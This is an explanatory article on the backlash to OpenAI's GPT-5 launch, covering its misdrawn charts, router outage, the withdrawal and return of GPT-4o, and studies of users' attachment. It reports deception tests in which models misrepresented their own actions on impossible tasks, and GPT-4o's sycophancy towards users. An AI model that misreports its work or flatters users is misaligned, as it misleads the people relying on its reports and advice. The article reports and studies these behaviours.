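# The GPT-5 launch backlash: misdrawn charts, a broken router and the return of GPT-4o

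## Launch day: what the charts showed and how the router failed

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, faced a wave of complaints after it released its model GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The complaints had three causes, which people often treat as one. OpenAI showed wrongly drawn charts in its launch broadcast, a component of the new system broke down for part of the first day, and the company gave no warning before removing GPT-4o, an older model that many users were fond of.

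ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, according to VentureBeat. By default they used GPT-4o, a May 2024 model with a warm, often flattering style. OpenAI also offered reasoning models such as o3, which work through intermediate steps before answering. These models handle hard problems better but are slower and cost more to run. Subscribers, who paid $20 a month for Plus or $200 for Pro, chose from a menu called the model picker, which listed GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this menu a "very confusing mess".

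GPT-5 was supposed to spare users from choosing a model from a menu. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), described one system with a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each message. OpenAI promised better coding, writing and health answers, fewer factual errors and less flattery than GPT-4o. Altman told journalists that using GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic", and Fortune (2025) reported that free users would get a reasoning model for the first time.

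### The charts

The launch broadcast relied on bar charts of test scores, and two of them were wrong. FlowingData, a data visualisation site, found one 5 minutes into the recording and the other 30 and a half minutes in.

The chart at five minutes showed results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model receives a code repository and a description of a real fault and has to write a fix. GPT-4o scored 30.8% and o3 69.1%. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without thinking and 74.9% with it, shown as a single bar with the extra 22.1 points stacked on top. o3's bar should have been 2.24 times as high as GPT-4o's, but the two were the same height on the slide. The 52.8% part of GPT-5's bar should have been about three quarters as high as o3's bar, but it rose well above it. Landymore, in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, judged it nearly twice as tall.

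A single mistake could explain all of this, if o3's bar was drawn at GPT-4o's height and the other bars were correct. The 52.8% part would then be 1.71 times as tall as o3's bar (52.8 divided by 30.8), which is fairly close to Landymore's estimate. The chart badly distorted the most important comparison. With thinking, GPT-5 beat o3 by 5.8 percentage points, so its bar should have been 8% taller. If o3's bar was drawn at GPT-4o's height, GPT-5's would look about 2.4 times as tall.

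The scores on that slide match those in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), a companion post OpenAI published the same day. In a footnote to that post, OpenAI disclosed that it ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It listed the 23 it left out and explained that they could not run on its infrastructure or that their solutions did not reliably pass there.

GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks corresponds to about 357 solved. If it had failed all 23 omitted tasks, its score on the full set would be 0.749 × 477 / 500, or about 71.5%. If it had solved them all, the score would be about 76.1%. OpenAI used the same 477 tasks in all its runs, so the same arithmetic puts o3 between 65.9% and 70.5%. Even if GPT-5 had failed all 23 and o3 had solved them all, GPT-5 would still lead by just under a point. The omission matters more when comparing GPT-5 with another company's model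 tested on all 500 tasks, because the missing tasks could erase a lead of a point or two.

OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a short prompt urging it to verify its solutions thoroughly, but left it out for o3, which OpenAI said did not benefit from it. All of these scores are the ones OpenAI showed that day, and newer models have long since passed them.

The chart shown thirty and a half minutes into the presentation covered deception, which OpenAI defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. For "coding deception", the slide gave 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3. Lower is better, so by these labels GPT-5 was slightly worse than the model it replaced, but its bar was much shorter. PC Gamer estimated that o3's bar was about three times as tall.

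OpenAI's written figure for GPT-5 was 16.5%. The company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the launch, rounds this to 0.17 and lists 0.47 for o3. With 16.5% in place of 50.0%, o3's bar should be 2.9 times as high as GPT-5's. PC Gamer saw almost exactly that ratio, so the mistake was in the 50.0% label and the bar's height was about right.

This agrees with Altman's explanation in a Reddit question session the next day. He said that one slide had wrong bars, which fits the coding chart, and that another had wrong numbers, which fits the deception chart.

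The mislabelled slide also hid one of OpenAI's better results. For the coding test, its researchers gave a model a programming task it could not complete, for example because it had no network access or the task was far too large, and measured how often its reply was deceptive. They ran similar tests with broken browsing tools and with questions about images they had removed.

| Share of deceptive responses | GPT-5 thinking | o3 |
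|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an insuperable obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
| Question about a missing image | 9% | 87% |

In the coding test, GPT-5 did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a large drop in deception was to be expected because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the share of deceptive responses fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5 when reasoning. This gain is smaller but probably more informative.

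On launch day, Kellogg (2025) mocked the faulty coding chart on Bluesky and noted that OpenAI had already corrected it. An hour later he posted the deception chart as well. Altman wrote on X of "a mega chart screwup from us". On Reddit he added that people had worked late and were very tired, and that "human error got in the way". He also maintained that the blog post and the system card had been accurate, but Landymore writes that OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post. The faulty versions are still in the recording of the broadcast, and it is unclear whether they ever appeared elsewhere.

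Several commentators wondered whether GPT-5 had drawn the charts, but OpenAI did not say. Altman's mention of human error doesn't rule this out, since a tired person could have failed to check a chart the model made. No public evidence settles whether the errors were deliberate, but haste seems more likely. Although the coding chart flattered GPT-5, the wrong label on the deception chart made the model look worse than it was, and OpenAI published the correct numbers the same day.

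### The router

The charts misled viewers about GPT-5. The router affected what people got when they used it.

The router sends each ChatGPT message to either the fast model or the reasoning model. According to OpenAI, the choice depends on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools such as web search, and the user's explicit wishes, such as "think hard about this". The company keeps training the router on data from real use, including when users switch models, how often they prefer one response to another, and measured correctness. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of the chosen model answers instead.

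So the name GPT-5 covered at least four models in ChatGPT, and users could not easily tell which one had written a given answer. Paid users could bypass the router by selecting "GPT-5 Thinking" in the model picker. Developers using the API, OpenAI's paid interface for building on its models, did not depend on the router, because there GPT-5 meant only the reasoning model. OpenAI planned to merge the parts into one model "in the near future".

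On 8 August Altman wrote on X that the "autoswitcher", his name for the router, had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Neither VentureBeat nor 9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* (2025) reports a technical cause or the exact hours of the outage.

The mechanism is easy to guess. If the router is down and the fast model answers everything, hard questions no longer reach the model built for them. OpenAI's coding chart, once redrawn, gives an idea of the cost: 52.8% without thinking against 74.9% with it. A programmer who had been using o3, at 69.1%, and who found it gone from the menu, could land on something 16 points weaker. (The comparison is rough. OpenAI offered more than one version of GPT-5 that answers with little or no reasoning, and the 52.8% need not belong to the one in ChatGPT.)

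On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models answered without web search, OpenAI measured 55% correct for GPT-5's reasoning model, 54% for o3, 46% for GPT-5's fast model and 44% for GPT-4o. These figures suggest that the outage made answers less accurate for people who used to pick reasoning models, while people who had only used GPT-4o would hardly have noticed a change in accuracy. The outage therefore does not explain the complaints about GPT-5's tone.

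It is hard to say how many of the first day's bad reviews were due to the outage. Users posted screenshots of elementary failures, such as a wrong solution to 5.9 = x + 5.11, but a screenshot does not show which model wrote the answer or whether the router was working at the time. Some users did not have GPT-5 yet. More than 24 hours after the launch, a writer at 9to5Mac had it on his iPhone but still got GPT-4o on his Mac and on the website. Altman attributed the slow rollout to the scale of the change and said that API traffic had about doubled in a day.

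William Falcon, the head of the AI company Lightning AI, thought GPT-5 had a more basic problem than routing. He told Goldman that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump, but that the step from four to five "was not noticeably better". If he was right, a working router would have improved the reception, but not enough to make it a good one.

### Repairs and doubts

Altman announced that OpenAI would restart the router and change its decision boundary, which determines whether a message goes to the fast model or the reasoning model. Fixing an outage doesn't require changing the boundary, so the change suggests that the router had been sending too many messages to the wrong model even when it was running. Altman also promised to show users which model was answering, make it easier to turn on thinking manually, and double the amount of GPT-5 use included in the Plus plan.

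On 12 August OpenAI added three GPT-5 settings to ChatGPT's model picker, which its *ChatGPT release notes* list as Auto, Fast and Thinking. Auto left the choice to the router, and the other two overrode it. Five days earlier, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had advertised "a single auto-switching system". Altman still maintained that most people would want Auto. Plus subscribers could now send 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking before a mini version took over, and the same update returned GPT-4o to the menu of all paying users by default. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that users could also hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had answered.

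Outside researchers disagreed about whether routing was a sound idea. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose laboratory studies routing, told Goldman that making it work is "very nontrivial" and compared it to building a recommendation system as good as Amazon's, which takes many specialists years. He suspected that GPT-5's router sometimes split one query between models and combined their replies, introducing small contradictions. He said he could not confirm this, and OpenAI's documents describe a choice between models but don't mention combining replies.

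Even so, You expected routing to last, partly because a company can save money by keeping older models in service for questions whose answers do not change. Robert Nishihara of the AI company Anyscale pointed to another advantage, that engineers can upgrade one component without retraining everything. Aiden Chaoyang He, a cofounder of TensorOpera, took the router as a sign that OpenAI could not train one very large model to do the whole job, though he too expected the field to alternate between routing specialised models and merging them.

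Users suspected that OpenAI was steering them to the cheap model to save money. Altman published relevant figures, which Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted on 10 August. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%.

Willison read the old numbers as a sign of how few people had ever used the picker to move up from GPT-4o. That seems right for Plus users, who had o3 in the menu, since about 93% of them did not use it on any given day. The figure for free users is harder to interpret because much of the increase may come from access they had not had before.

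The numbers are evidence against the crudest version of the suspicion, that OpenAI wanted only to cut its computing bill. A company with that aim would not more than triple the share of subscribers who use its expensive model. But the numbers count users and don't measure how many messages got a reasoned answer. A former o3 user whose hard questions now went to the fast model half the time would still appear in the 24%. The figures are also Altman's own, from a week when he had a strong reason to publish good ones, and some of the Plus users will have chosen GPT-5 Thinking by hand.

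### What became of automatic routing

OpenAI later withdrew automatic switching to the reasoning model, starting with users on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, when it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. From then on, they got the fast model, by now named Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said its aim was "to maximize choice", which is odd because those users could already select Thinking and had now lost the option of letting the router decide. Saving money is an obvious alternative motive, but OpenAI did not mention it. If free users choose a reasoning model as rarely as they did before August 2025, most of the increase that Altman had reported for them will have disappeared.

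OpenAI phased out the router for paying users in stages. On 17 March 2026 it moved Auto out of the model picker's main list and made it an option named "Auto-switch to Thinking" under a "Configure" button. On 10 June it renamed the thinking levels Medium, High and Extra High, and Plus and Pro users could choose in their settings whether Instant could switch to Medium automatically. On 14 September, thirteen months after the launch, OpenAI retired that switching for Plus and Pro users worldwide, though ChatGPT can still change models for safety purposes.

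OpenAI had promised a single model in the near future. It seems to have arrived in October 2026, when GPT-6 Sol began to serve Plus and Pro users at whichever level they pick, from Instant to Extra High.

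## How GPT-4o was removed and restored within days

The loudest complaint of launch week was about the models that GPT-5 had replaced, and a working router would not have settled it. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single grievance on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users.

### What disappeared, and for whom

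In its release notes of 7 August, OpenAI named eight models that it would retire from ChatGPT: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.5, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. Old conversations reopened with the model OpenAI considered the closest replacement, so a chat with GPT-4o continued with GPT-5, and a chat with o3 continued with GPT-5 Thinking.

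Access to the older models depended on the user's plan. Free and Plus users could not switch back to GPT-4o. 9to5Mac (2025) reports that Pro subscribers kept it as an option, although OpenAI's notice did not mention this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes a complaint from the software entrepreneur Levelsio that is consistent with this report, saying ChatGPT "won't let me switch back to 4o cause I'm on Plus". Organisations on the Enterprise and Edu plans kept the older models for 60 days, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. Developers could still use them through the API.

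OpenAI gave users notice of other removals. In April 2025 it announced GPT-4's removal from ChatGPT 20 days ahead. On 7 August itself, it gave users of Standard Voice Mode, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud, 30 days' warning. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said the company had wanted to simplify the menu because the vast majority of users never left the default model. In an interview with The Verge, copied in aggregoctt's *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, he called dropping GPT-4o without at least a transition period "a miss".

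A hint of the backlash came five days before the launch, when about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had switched off after two months' notice. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, it was easy to dismiss many of the mourners as kooks. OpenAI made a similar joke in its launch broadcast by having a eulogy for GPT-4o written during one demonstration.

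### What users complained about

Some users lost models they had relied on for different tasks. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes one who asked, "What kind of corporation deletes a workflow of 8 models overnight." This user had used GPT-4o for ideas, o3 for logic, GPT-4.5 for writing and o3-pro for research, and cancelled a Plus subscription over the change. OpenAI's notice also put the number of models at eight, but the Plus plan had not included o3-pro. Another user, whom Willison quotes, did not need "a pro coding model" and relied on GPT-4o for role-play and long creative projects.

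Subscribers also ran out of messages sooner. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) lists usage limits among the main complaints of 8 August, and TechRadar's *GPT-5 just got a big new upgrade* (2025) puts the launch limit for GPT-5 Thinking at 200 messages. Altman promised on 10 August that the limits for every class of model would soon be higher than before GPT-5, which implies some had been lower.

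The new model's tone bothered a wider group. Users found its replies short and cold, and some compared it to an "overworked secretary", a phrase that Language Log's *Baby talk* takes from Ars Technica. Users made the same complaint in Chinese. Xiangyi Lin, a doctoral student in religious studies at Heidelberg, read posts on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that week, and reports in *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (2025) that users called GPT-5 mechanical, rigid and "somewhat condescending".

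Others grieved for the models they had lost. "My 4.o was like my best friend when I needed one," one Reddit user wrote, adding that it "feels like someone died". On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people in relationships with chatbots, a user said they were scared to talk to GPT-5 "because it feels like cheating". A woman posting as Moll wrote that GPT-4o had calmed her during rocket attacks. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. One user described GPT-4.5 as "my only friend".

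Journalists and bloggers pick the most striking posts, so these quotations show what kinds of complaint people made but not how common each kind was. Researchers later counted the complaints of each kind.

### From 8 to 12 August

Press accounts differ on when GPT-4o came back. Platformer reports that Altman announced its return on Sunday 10 August, while Lin dates the restoration to the 9th. Altman's posts show that on Friday 8 August, about a day after the launch, he promised to bring it back.

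That day Altman and colleagues took questions on r/ChatGPT, and the thread filled with requests for the old model. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that several people said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Altman first replied that OpenAI was looking into letting Plus users keep GPT-4o and, as VentureBeat quotes him, "trying to gather more data on the tradeoffs". At about 11:54 Pacific time he wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and said OpenAI would bring the model back for Plus users and watch how much they used it before deciding how long to support it. He promised the same on X, along with the doubled limits for GPT-5, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces.

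The option seems to have reached some subscribers within hours. A user's note dated 8 August, *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025), says that turning on "Show legacy models" in the general settings brought GPT-4o back to the menu. Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reports that the option arrived over the weekend. Both can be true if OpenAI released the setting gradually, as it did GPT-5.

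On Saturday 9 August OpenAI moved GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro into the main part of the model picker. On Sunday Altman announced that OpenAI was "significantly increasing rate limits for reasoning" for Plus users, in a post that Dataconomy (2025) reprints. The new limit was to be 3,000 messages a week. Platformer reports this increase and GPT-4o's return together, which may explain its date. Altman's long post about attachment followed. Lin dates it to 11 August, though it may still have been the evening of 10 August in California.

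On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to the model picker by default for all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice if the company ever removed it again. A separate setting, "Show additional models", restored o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. Only Pro subscribers got GPT-4.5, because, Altman wrote, "it costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run the models).

Free users did not get GPT-4o back. It had been their default model until the launch, and now it cost at least $20 a month. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* compares the sequence to a drug dealer's first dose. Mowshowitz puts the share of ChatGPT users who pay nothing at 98%, so the restoration was open to roughly one user in fifty. People attached to a particular model were probably more likely than average to be subscribers, but OpenAI published no figures on that.

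Some of those who got GPT-4o back doubted that it was the same model. The 8 August note said that its answers seemed closer to GPT-5's, though this was based on only a little testing. When asked about it, GPT-4o replied that OpenAI could have changed its behaviour behind the scenes. That reply is not evidence, because a model cannot observe how its maker is running it.

### Why the two models felt different

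GPT-4o's manner had already caused problems for OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company updated the model, advertising "subtle changes to the way it responds". Four days later it withdrew the update because of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. The withdrawal removed the worst of the flattery, but GPT-4o remained warm and talkative, and it was ChatGPT's default model for three more months.

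OpenAI then built tests for sycophancy and trained GPT-5 to avoid it, using examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily. *Introducing GPT-5* reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them, so neither figure is the rate in ordinary conversation. OpenAI also promised fewer emojis and expected GPT-5 to feel like "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence".

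In the same post, the company acknowledged that "reducing sycophancy can come with reductions in user satisfaction", but it expected GPT-5's other gains to keep people happy. It underestimated how many people would mind. Users who wanted more warmth could choose a preset personality called Listener from launch day, but they had to find it in the settings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, said he would expect protests like these if OpenAI had made real progress against sycophancy and manipulation. If it had, he thought, the company had made the right choice. Mowshowitz wrote that people had got "their sycophant back". A Reddit user he quotes objected that most people wanted GPT-4o for creative work and had no interest in its over-the-top praise.

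The sycophancy figures don't show which view is right, because OpenAI's tests measured flattery and agreement, while users were also complaining about short answers, a cold tone and weaker fiction. A model can be curt without being more honest. On 15 August OpenAI conceded that GPT-5 had come across as "too reserved and professional". It made the model warmer and reported no rise in sycophancy on its own tests, which suggests that much of the coldness had been unnecessary.

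Tastes also differed more than the protests suggested. Mowshowitz tried an online test in which people choose between answers from the two models. He picked GPT-5 eleven times and GPT-4o nine times, found many of the answers essentially the same, and usually hated both answers.

### Altman's argument about attachment

In his long post, most of which Kellogg preserved, Altman said he was giving his current thinking and not OpenAI's official position. He was struck that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and added in brackets that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users "depended on in their workflows". He wrote that OpenAI had been tracking such attachment for about a year. This is somewhat at odds with another of his posts from those days, in which he admitted that the company "for sure underestimated"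 how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

He thought users in a fragile mental state who were prone to delusion were most at risk. He argued that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play but a small percentage cannot, and that a chatbot should not reinforce their delusions. He considered that case extreme and fairly easy to judge. He worried more about subtler cases, such as a person who feels better after each conversation but is drifting away from their long-term well-being without noticing, or one who wants to use ChatGPT less and feels unable to.

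But he also called user freedom a core principle. OpenAI would generally "treat adult users like adults", though he thought that sometimes meant pushing back to make sure they were getting what they really wanted. He said many people already used ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach. If they were getting good advice, moving towards their own goals and growing more satisfied with life over the years, OpenAI would be proud of that, even if they relied on it a lot. He was uneasy about billions of people trusting an AI with their most important decisions, but he expected it to happen. He was hopeful because ChatGPT can ask users how they are doing, and because OpenAI can explain nuanced issues to its models.

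Altman's test is reasonable because it judges reliance by the user's own goals, but it is very hard to apply. It requires evidence about people's lives over years, and someone who is drifting away from their goals without noticing can't report it when questioned in ChatGPT. The test also doesn't justify OpenAI's decision on 7 August to cut off GPT-4o users whether or not they were doing well with it. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose TikTok video Willison describes, pointed out that a chatbot should be more careful with life advice, but that losing it without warning could hurt people who already relied on it. On that view, the case for notice is stronger when users are more dependent.

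An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that "the long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me". He had received quite a few messages asking for the model's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o".

On 14 August Altman told a group of reporters over dinner, "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout" (Platformer, *My dinner with Altman*). The company had assumed that almost everyone would be happy with a better model. He himself felt "not an ounce" of grief for GPT-4o. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his estimate that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT, though he did not explain how he knew. With 700 million weekly users, even a tenth of a percent would be 700,000 people.

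### Was it only about feelings?

Lin objected that this account left out half of the protest. Many critics had complained about GPT-5's poor answers and losing the right to choose a model, and some posted side-by-side screenshots in which GPT-4o did better. In her reading, Altman and GPT-5's defenders attributed the whole reaction to emotional attachment, and some defenders dismissed the critics as lonely people who did no real work. She also found Altman's comments about delusion as condescending as users had found GPT-5.

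The interview she cites, in which Altman spoke of users wanting a "yes man", is weak evidence because it appeared on 8 August and he may well have recorded it before the protests began. That week he also addressed the practical complaints by raising the limits, promising to show which model was answering, and bringing back o3 and GPT-4.1, which few people seem to have missed as companions.

She is right about the emphasis, though. Altman mentioned the broken workflows only once, in parentheses, in a long post about fragile users, and he continued to say that GPT-5 was better in most ways. The screenshots do not prove him wrong, because users chose which ones to post and the router had been down for part of the first day. But a model that scores higher on most tests can still be worse at the one task a subscriber pays for.

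People could object to the lack of notice whatever they thought of users' attachment to GPT-4o. Daring Fireball had little sympathy for people who had lost a companion ("These people need help") and thought it unreasonable to expect old models to stay forever, but agreed that paying customers could expect some warning. Platformer wanted several months' notice, except where a model posed a risk of catastrophic harm.

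OpenAI's later explanation was closer to Lin's than to Altman's. In *Retiring GPT-4o and older models*, the company wrote that it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to newer models, and because they preferred its style and warmth.

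## What research found about users' attachment to GPT-4o

Altman had described the protest as mostly about attachment, while Lin thought the loss of choice and poor answers mattered just as much. Some researchers have since counted how often protesters wrote about each topic, and others have tested whether the newer models were colder.

### The first week of #keep4o

The movement against GPT-4o's removal took its name from the hashtag #keep4o. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and more than half of the accounts posted only once.

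Two researchers read every post and gave it any of ten labels that fitted. About 27% of posts showed relational attachment, treating GPT-4o as something like a friend, partner or source of comfort. About 13% showed reliance on the model as a working tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6.3% showed both. The researchers agreed on 95% of their decisions, but most labels were rare, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, averaged about 0.51, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is only moderate agreement.

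The 13% figure is misleading because only 55 posts (3.7%) were labeled for productivity. Most of the rest must come from a label for feeling understood, respected and validated, which sounds more like attachment than a workflow. The 27% relational share leaves out a label for treating the model as more than a tool, although Lai's codebook lists that label under relationships. Including it raises the share to at least 35%.

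None of the ten labels covers complaints about the quality of GPT-5's answers, and 59% of the posts got no label, so the labels don't measure how many protesters cared about quality. Lai quotes people who found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable for professional work, but does not count them.

### Did lost choice drive the protest?

Lai suspected that losing the choice of model had turned private disappointment into a public campaign. To test this, Lai searched the posts for phrases about lost choice, such as "no option" or "forced", and for rights language, such as "consent" or "democracy". Of the posts that mentioned lost choice, 27.7% also used rights language, compared with 14.9% of the others.

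The risk ratio, which is the first share divided by the second, was 1.85, so rights language was nearly twice as common in posts about lost choice. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.28 to 2.68, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the calculation treats posts as independent when some accounts wrote dozens. For the language of grief and betrayal, the ratio was 1.44, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.28. Because that interval includes 1, the result is consistent with no difference.

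Among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share using rights language jumped to 51.6% (16 of 31). With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. Lai treats the jump as suggestive.

None of this shows that lost choice caused the protest. Everyone posting had seen OpenAI remove the same model in the same week, so Lai could compare only how people wrote about the loss, not users who had lost their choice with users who had kept it. Someone who already thinks about technology in terms of rights may well write "forced" and "consent" in the same post. The word lists could also create some of the link, because "consent" is on the rights list and Lai's examples of forceful wording include "removed without consent". Lai writes of associations in the methods section but calls lost choice "a key catalyst" in the abstract, which overstates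 the evidence.

The search also missed about nine-tenths of the posts that the human readers had marked as mentioning lost choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the readers marked about 665 posts (45%), counting remarks that the model had vanished without warning. About 340 posts (23%) mentioned lost choice explicitly. That makes lost choice roughly as common a theme as attachment. Repeating the comparison on the posts the readers marked would be a much better test than the published one, which rests on about 83 posts.

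### Eight months of posts

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) tracked the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 authors in 38 languages and kept the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into them.

About 40% of these posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Of those that did, 36.7% cited trust and relational continuity, 30.6% the model's style and the quality of its replies, 29.3% users' rights, and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent replacement; a post could count towards two reasons. Only 11.4% cited personal support and a shared history of collaboration, the category that includes help with work. Nearly two thirds of the posts in that category also cited trust, so practical and emotional reliance often overlapped.

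Almost half of the posts contained a demand. Of these, 46.3% called for accountability, such as an explanation from OpenAI or an admission of the effects on users, and 42.1% called for access to GPT-4o. Barely 1% called for compensation or another specific remedy.

Wu's totals combine several disputes. Posting spiked in August 2025 and rose higher still around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026. In between, users objected to safety routing, OpenAI's practice of sending sensitive or emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Much of the demand for accountability may therefore have come from events after launch week.

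The classification is also provisional. Wu checked the coding of reasons using 200 posts, five language models and one human reader. The reader's agreement with the majority of the models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons and was 0.62 for trust. Wu has not yet checked the coding of demands, so the four-point difference between accountability and access may not be reliable.

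### Japanese and English posts

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Emotional attachment appeared in 58 (78%) of the Japanese posts and 29 (38%) of the English ones. Random sampling alone is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, even with 150 posts.

The posts were not a random sample of Japanese and English-speaking users. Naito searched for terms such as "4o", which favours people who missed that model, and placed ambiguous posts in the more emotional category. Naito and GPT-5 Thinking classified the posts separately, and Naito settled the disagreements. The reported kappa of 0.82 looks like a mistake, because 27 disagreements in 150 posts is 82% agreement before correcting for chance. Kappa includes that correction and would be about 0.7.

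Naito attributes the gap to a more interdependent sense of self in Japan, but did not test this. Differences in how people post on X could also explain it. The study is good evidence that English posts alone give an incomplete picture of the protest, but weak evidence of differences between national cultures.

The three studies are easier to compare when each figure is a share of all the posts classified:

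| Study | Posts classified | Attachment | Users' rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482, in English | 27% | about 15% |
| Wu | 57,419, in many languages | 15% | 12% |
| Naito | 76 in English, 74 in Japanese | 38% and 78% | not counted |

Lai counted attachment wherever it appeared, while Wu counted it only when someone gave it as a reason. Attachment therefore may not have faded between the week Lai studied and the eight months Wu studied.

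### Beyond the hashtag

Studies of #keep4o posts sample people who have already taken a side. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) avoided this problem by analysing 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI companies and their chatbots. It used a language model to judge whether posts were positive, negative or neutral about a given AI model, and compared sentiment before and after each release.

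After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative reactions rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5, the worst result for any OpenAI release in the study. Complaints about removed features, forced upgrades, declining performance and inconsistent behaviour all increased. The mood partly recovered with the next version, GPT-5.1, mainly because people complained less, not because they were enthusiastic.

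The broken router and the lower usage limits came in the same period, so the 10.3 points reflect the whole launch. Still, the mix of complaints supports Lin's view that the anger was not only about lost companionship.

Posts that complained about removed features and forced upgrades often also described GPT-4o as a familiar companion that OpenAI had taken away. One of Lai's protesters expressed both grievances in one sentence, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," so it makes little sense to ask which of the two drove that person.

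Lost choice and attachment seem to explain different things. OpenAI removed eight models on the same day, yet the movement took its name from GPT-4o. Lost choice alone can't explain that, though GPT-4o was the default and so had the most users to lose. Users had also been fond of the model for months without needing to organise, so attachment alone can't explain the timing. The February retirement offers a rough check on how much the lack of notice mattered. OpenAI gave about two weeks' warning that time, and Wu found more posts than in August. The comparison is imperfect because the movement had had six months to grow, but notice clearly did not satisfy these users.

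### Were the later models colder?

Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the models directly in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. The protest had begun when OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, though they present it as a response to the company's January 2026 announcement that it would retire the model.

A clinical psychologist wrote scripts for 14 conversations of ten user messages each, eight about mental health and six about companionship. The scripted users included a lonely retiree growing dependent on the chatbot, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, and a user who tried to guilt the chatbot into giving medical advice. Keeman and Keeman ran each script five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. The user's messages stayed the same whatever the model answered.

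Another language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, using instructions based on clinical psychology. The measures included empathy (recognising and validating the user's feelings), crisis detection (noticing danger and responding suitably) and advice safety (avoiding harmful advice or advice best left to a professional).

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
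|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

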